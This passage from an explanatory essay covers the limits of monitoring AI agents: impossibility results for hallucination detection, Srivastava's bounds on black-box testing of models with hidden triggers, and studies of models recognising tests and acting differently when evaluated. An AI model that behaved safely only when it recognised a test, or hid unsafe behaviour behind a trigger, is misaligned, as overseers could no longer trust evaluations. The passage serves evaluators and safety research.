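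To find out whether a monitor also detects bad runs, the hospital would have to ask its agent each question several times and compare scores only between answers to the same question. Only questions that the agent sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly are usable. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had 142 such tasks, which let them reliably detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or higher. If a fifth of the hospital's questions gave mixed results, the hospital would need about 700 questions for similar precision.

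## What no outside monitor can establish

Better monitors might fix many of the failures described so far, but two formal results set limits that apply to any monitor as long as the results' premises hold. Karbasi and colleagues (April 2025) studied whether a detector can learn from examples to recognise a language model that hallucinates. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studied how accurately a tester can predict failures that depend on a condition rare in testing but common in use.

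### The detection game

Karbasi and colleagues adapted a game that E. Mark Gold devised in the 1960s to study how a learner could work out a language from example sentences. A "language" is any set of strings. Here the strings stand for statements, and the target language, K, contains all the correct ones. The detector has a list of possible languages, L₁, L₂, L₃, …, that includes K. An adversary reveals the members of K one by one, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears.

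The language model is represented by a second set, G, which contains every string it can output. The detector can check whether any particular string is in G. After each example, it must judge whether the model hallucinates, which here means that G contains at least one string outside K. The detector succeeds if its judgments are all correct from some point onwards, however late that point comes.

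Suppose each language Lᵢ contains the multiples of i, the target is L₄, and the model outputs every even number. The first example is 12, which belongs to L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄, L₆ and L₁₂. The second is 8, which leaves only L₁, L₂ and L₄. No further example will eliminate L₁ or L₂, because both contain every multiple of 4. The detector should therefore guess the smallest language that fits, which is the multiples of the examples' greatest common divisor. After 12 and 8, that is L₄. The model outputs 2, which is not in L₄, so the detector correctly reports a hallucination.

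Early verdicts can be wrong. After the first example, 12, the detector would guess L₁₂ and wrongly flag a model that outputs only multiples of 4. The guess must settle on L₄ by the time the number 4 appears, but the detector cannot determine when the guess has settled. After 12, 8 and 20, the next example could still be 6, which would mean that the target was L₂ or L₁.

### Why correct examples are usually not enough

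Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector exists for a collection of languages exactly when a learner could identify K from the same examples. In one half of the proof, as in the example above, the detector identifies K and can then search for any model output that is not in K.

The other half turns a detector into a learner. The learner runs the detector on each language that fits the examples so far, treating that language as the model's output. If the language contains anything outside K, the detector will eventually report a hallucination. If it lacks some member of K, the learner will rule it out when that member appears among the examples. Eventually, the first language on the list that passes both tests will be K.

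Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections of languages a learner can identify. Each language in the collection must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members that no smaller language inside it contains. The tell-tale for L₄ is the number 4, because the smaller languages inside L₄, such as L₈ and L₁₂, do not contain it.

Most collections fail this condition. Suppose an endless reference work has numbered statements, and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. The model repeats every statement. The adversary withholds statement 1 and reveals the others as true, in order. The detector must eventually report a hallucination, because if statement 1 were false, it would otherwise be wrong forever. As soon as it does, the adversary reveals statement 1 as true, withholds the lowest-numbered statement not yet shown, and reveals later ones until the detector reports a hallucination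 again. Repeating this eventually reveals every statement, so all of them are true, but the detector keeps returning to the wrong verdict.

A statement missing from the examples may be false, or it may not have appeared yet. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026), a paper on the limits of machine learning, explains that, in general, a learner without negative examples cannot distinguish a language from a larger one that contains it.

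Producing correct statements is easier in this game than detecting false ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, for every countable collection (one that can be written as a list), a program can learn to produce new strings that are all correct after some point. With the reference work, a program that always gives a higher number than any it has seen or produced will make at most one mistake, without ever having to find out which statement is false.

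### Adding labelled errors

Detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the examples include labelled errors. In this version, every possible string eventually appears, marked as correct or incorrect. The detector reports a hallucination once it finds that the model outputs a string marked incorrect, so it eventually flags any model that makes errors and never flags one that makes none.

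This detector does little more than look up answers in a key that eventually covers everything, so it does not have to generalise from one error to another. A hospital might have 1,000 labelled answers and need a monitor that works on questions outside that set. Karbasi and colleagues' result is a good reason to collect errors as well as correct answers, but they leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether detection still works when some labels are wrong.

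### What carries over to practice

Monitors trained only on successes can be useful despite the impossibility result. Dubey's monitor learned from healthy runs alone and caught many repeated actions and tool errors. The theorem rules out a guarantee that verdicts will eventually be correct for every language in a collection, whatever order the examples come in. A monitor that catches 80% of an agent's failures is useful without such a guarantee. The positive result is equally limited, since a detector could get its first million verdicts wrong and still succeed in the limit.

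Another objection is that the game has no prompts. "6 mg per kilogram" can be the right dose of one drug and the wrong dose of another, but in the game a string is either correct or not. Treating each question and its answer as one string would fix this, but the set K would then have to include the correct answers to every possible question and stay the same when guidelines changed. The lack of prompts makes the game less realistic, but it does not make detection any easier.

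A more serious problem is that the verdict applies to the whole model, so one false string is enough to make "the model hallucinates" correct. Every current model hallucinates sometimes. A hospital already knows this and needs to find out which answers are wrong. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying the easier task of deciding whether the density of hallucinations is above a chosen limit.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, relax the generation problem in a similar way. They let a program make mistakes forever, provided that the share of steps with a mistake stays within a limit in the long run. For some collections, no program can stop making mistakes, but one can make them so rarely that their share falls to zero. Every such collection is too large to list, so the theorem about detection does not cover it. Accepting a low error rate can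 therefore change what is possible, though the paper does not cover detectors.

The game also leaves out how often the model gives each answer, because G records only whether the model can output a string. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT depend on those frequencies, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Guaranteeing detection from frequencies would require assuming that false answers vary more than true ones, and that assumption fails when the model consistently repeats the same error.

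### A condition that tests rarely meet

Srivastava's result does involve rates and sample sizes. It concerns a model whose behaviour changes when its input meets a condition called a trigger. The trigger need not be deliberate. One of his examples is a self-driving car that engineers tested on very few snowy roads and sold to someone in a snowy region. Similarly, a vendor might test the medical agent almost entirely on questions about adults and then sell it to a hospital where half the patients are children.

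The trigger occurs in a share ε of test queries and a share δ of deployment queries. The loss gap L is the model's average loss on queries with the trigger minus its average loss on queries without it. If loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, a model that always fails on trigger queries and never fails on others has L = 1. The tester wants to estimate the model's average loss in deployment but can see only its outputs and has no sample of deployment queries.

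Another premise is that the unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one whenever the trigger is absent. With m random test queries, there is then a (1 − ε)ᵐ chance that the tester sees nothing to distinguish the two models. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of them, the expected error of any estimate is at least:

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

A single estimate cannot be close to two very different failure rates. Suppose the safe model never fails and the unsafe one fails on 50% of deployment queries. An estimate of 0% is right for the first but 50 percentage points too low for the second, and an estimate of 25% is off by 25 points for both. Whatever estimate the tester chooses, the average error across the two models is at least 25 points. This argument gives a lower bound of δL/2. Srivastava's proof takes a looser step and gets half that.

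The table uses δ = 0.5, L = 1 and ε = 0.00001, so the trigger appears in one test query in 100,000.

| Test queries | Chance that none has the trigger | Minimum expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.046 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.000006 |

With 10,000 queries, the expected error for one of the two models is at least 11 percentage points. A tester who reports 0% after seeing no failures has an expected error of at least 45 points on the unsafe model.

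The premise that the models match perfectly without the trigger may be false. If the medical agent gets children's doses wrong because it is bad at multiplication, it will also get some weight-based adult doses wrong. A tester who notices those errors could guess that children's doses need checking. The theorem covers only failures that don't affect answers to ordinary queries, so it doesn't apply to a case like this.

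### When the tester chooses each query

A tester can also use earlier answers to choose the next query, as ProbeLLM does. To cover this case, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs. Every new query then has the same chance ε of hitting it, however cleverly the tester chooses. The chance of at least one hit in m queries is no more than mε, and the minimum expected error is:

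(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same ε and L and 10,000 queries, this bound is about 0.000002, some 50,000 times smaller than the bound for random test queries. The scattering that keeps the tester from finding the trigger also makes the trigger rare in deployment. Users hit it with an average probability of ε rather than δ, so the average failure rates of the safe and unsafe models differ by only εL, and an estimate of zero would be wrong by one in 100,000 on average.

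The small bound does not prove that an adaptive search will find triggers that random tests miss. Srivastava leaves open how much such a search helps with less extreme models. Testing inputs close to a known failure should help if the trigger covers a compact region, but not if the inputs that set it off are scattered.

The gap becomes large again if deployment queries can depend on where the trigger is. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, Srivastava shows that a model can be unsafe on every deployment query even though an efficient outside tester without a secret key cannot distinguish it from a safe model.

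### Whether models behave differently in tests

Srivastava's proofs need only one model with a hidden trigger, and he acknowledges that they do not show that typical trained models have one. Such worst cases may be untypical, which would limit how widely the theorem applies but would not refute it. How reassuring this is depends on whether real models meet the theorem's premises.

The most obvious trigger would be any sign that a conversation is real, since developers' tests often look artificial. A model would have to recognise the difference and act on it.

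Models can easily recognize some tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 recorded conversations and runs and asked whether each was a test. It identified between 98.9% and 100% of traditional tests, depending on the type, and wrongly labelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests. It seemed to rely largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

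These figures come close to Srivastava's premises. If a model misbehaved whenever a conversation did not look like a test to GPT-5.2, ε would be at most 1.1% and δ about 95%. At 1.1%, 300 tests would have only a 4% chance of missing the behaviour. But on the kinds of test the model always recognised, ε would be close to zero, and more of the same tests would hardly help.

Open-weight models seem less able to recognise tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of 37 such models could recognise tests better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714. They also measured whether the models' behaviour changed and how easily a tester could control it. Only one of 15 correlations between the measures was significant, so a model's skill at recognising tests is a poor guide to whether it will behave differently in them.

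Evidence is mixed on whether models act on the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%, meaning that they complied with requests more readily in one setting than in the other by more than that amount. It also cites a finding that models' explicit remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. But OpenAI reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

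Testers can look for signs of test awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment-test runs, depending on the type of test, and in 0.018% of real conversations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check, in which the rate on most of the developer's safety tests matched the usual rate on deployment prompts. Its developers note that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of one. An outsider who sees only final answers also misses most of these remarks, because they tend to appear in the model's private reasoning.

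More realistic tests can remove some clues that a model is being tested, but perhaps not all. The UK AI Security Institute compared its tests with records of its own staff using Claude Code, a programming agent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that many of the risks it studies arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, even if the surrounding software is realistic.

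### Access to internals

Someone who can read a model's internal activations might detect a trigger that its outputs do not show. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested this on six open-weight models and found that, in each one, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The models therefore represent the difference internally, but the classifier does not show whether they will act on it.

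Access to a model's internals removes the black-box premise, so Srivastava's lower bounds no longer apply, but it does not guarantee a good estimate. Srivastava offers one that uses a classifier to detect the trigger from the internals, but he also gives this tester a random sample of deployment queries, so the comparison changes two premises at once. With such a sample and a reliable verifier, an outsider would not need the internals. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 checked answers are enough to estimate the failure rate to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence.

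The proof of the internal method also contains an error. Suppose 10% of queries have the trigger, the model fails on all of those and no others, and the classifier is right 75% of the time on queries with and without the trigger. Srivastava's formulas, which should correct for the classifier's mistakes, give a failure rate of about −3% even with unlimited data, when the true rate is 10%. A better correction might work, but the tester would still have to know how accurate the classifier is on trigger queries. Measuring that takes labelled examples of the trigger, which the tests lack.

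A model's internals help even less with factual errors. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues that factual truth lies outside the model, so in the worst case no internal signal can certify it. A program can sometimes certify that the supplied evidence supports an answer. An outsider who has both the answer and the evidence can run this check, but a supported answer can still be false.

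### Monitoring deployment itself

Live monitoring is the most direct answer to Srivastava's theorem, which assumes that the tester never sees deployment queries. If half the hospital's questions have the trigger, a random sample of ten will miss it only 0.1% of the time, so the bound for test queries is irrelevant. But monitoring can reveal the problem only after the agent has begun to fail in use.

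Developers can get some of the same benefit before release by running the new model on real past conversations. When Williams and colleagues did this, all three of their measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real traffic. This weakens the premise but does not eliminate it, because the replayed conversations come from an earlier period and an earlier model.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that change. For programming agents, Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. They showed another model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. At first, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the simulator was given access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses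 and read-only network services.

Outsiders rarely have recent private data. Forecasts from the public WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. According to OpenAI, the forecasts from public data were least accurate for technical and agentic misbehaviour, the kinds that matter most for agents.

Live monitoring also needs a verifier. Srivastava's proof for random test queries assumes that an unsafe model's outputs on trigger queries are completely different from a safe model's, so a single output is enough to tell them apart. But a wrong dose looks much like a right one, so a judge that relies on the same outdated guideline as the agent would find no more errors in live answers than in the vendor's tests.

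The theorem by Karbasi and colleagues also applies to live monitoring unless someone checks the agent's answers. More traffic shows more of the agent's output, but not which answers are wrong. If pharmacists check a random sample of the answers, including some that the monitor did not flag, they can estimate the agent's failure rate and collect the labelled errors that a detector needs.
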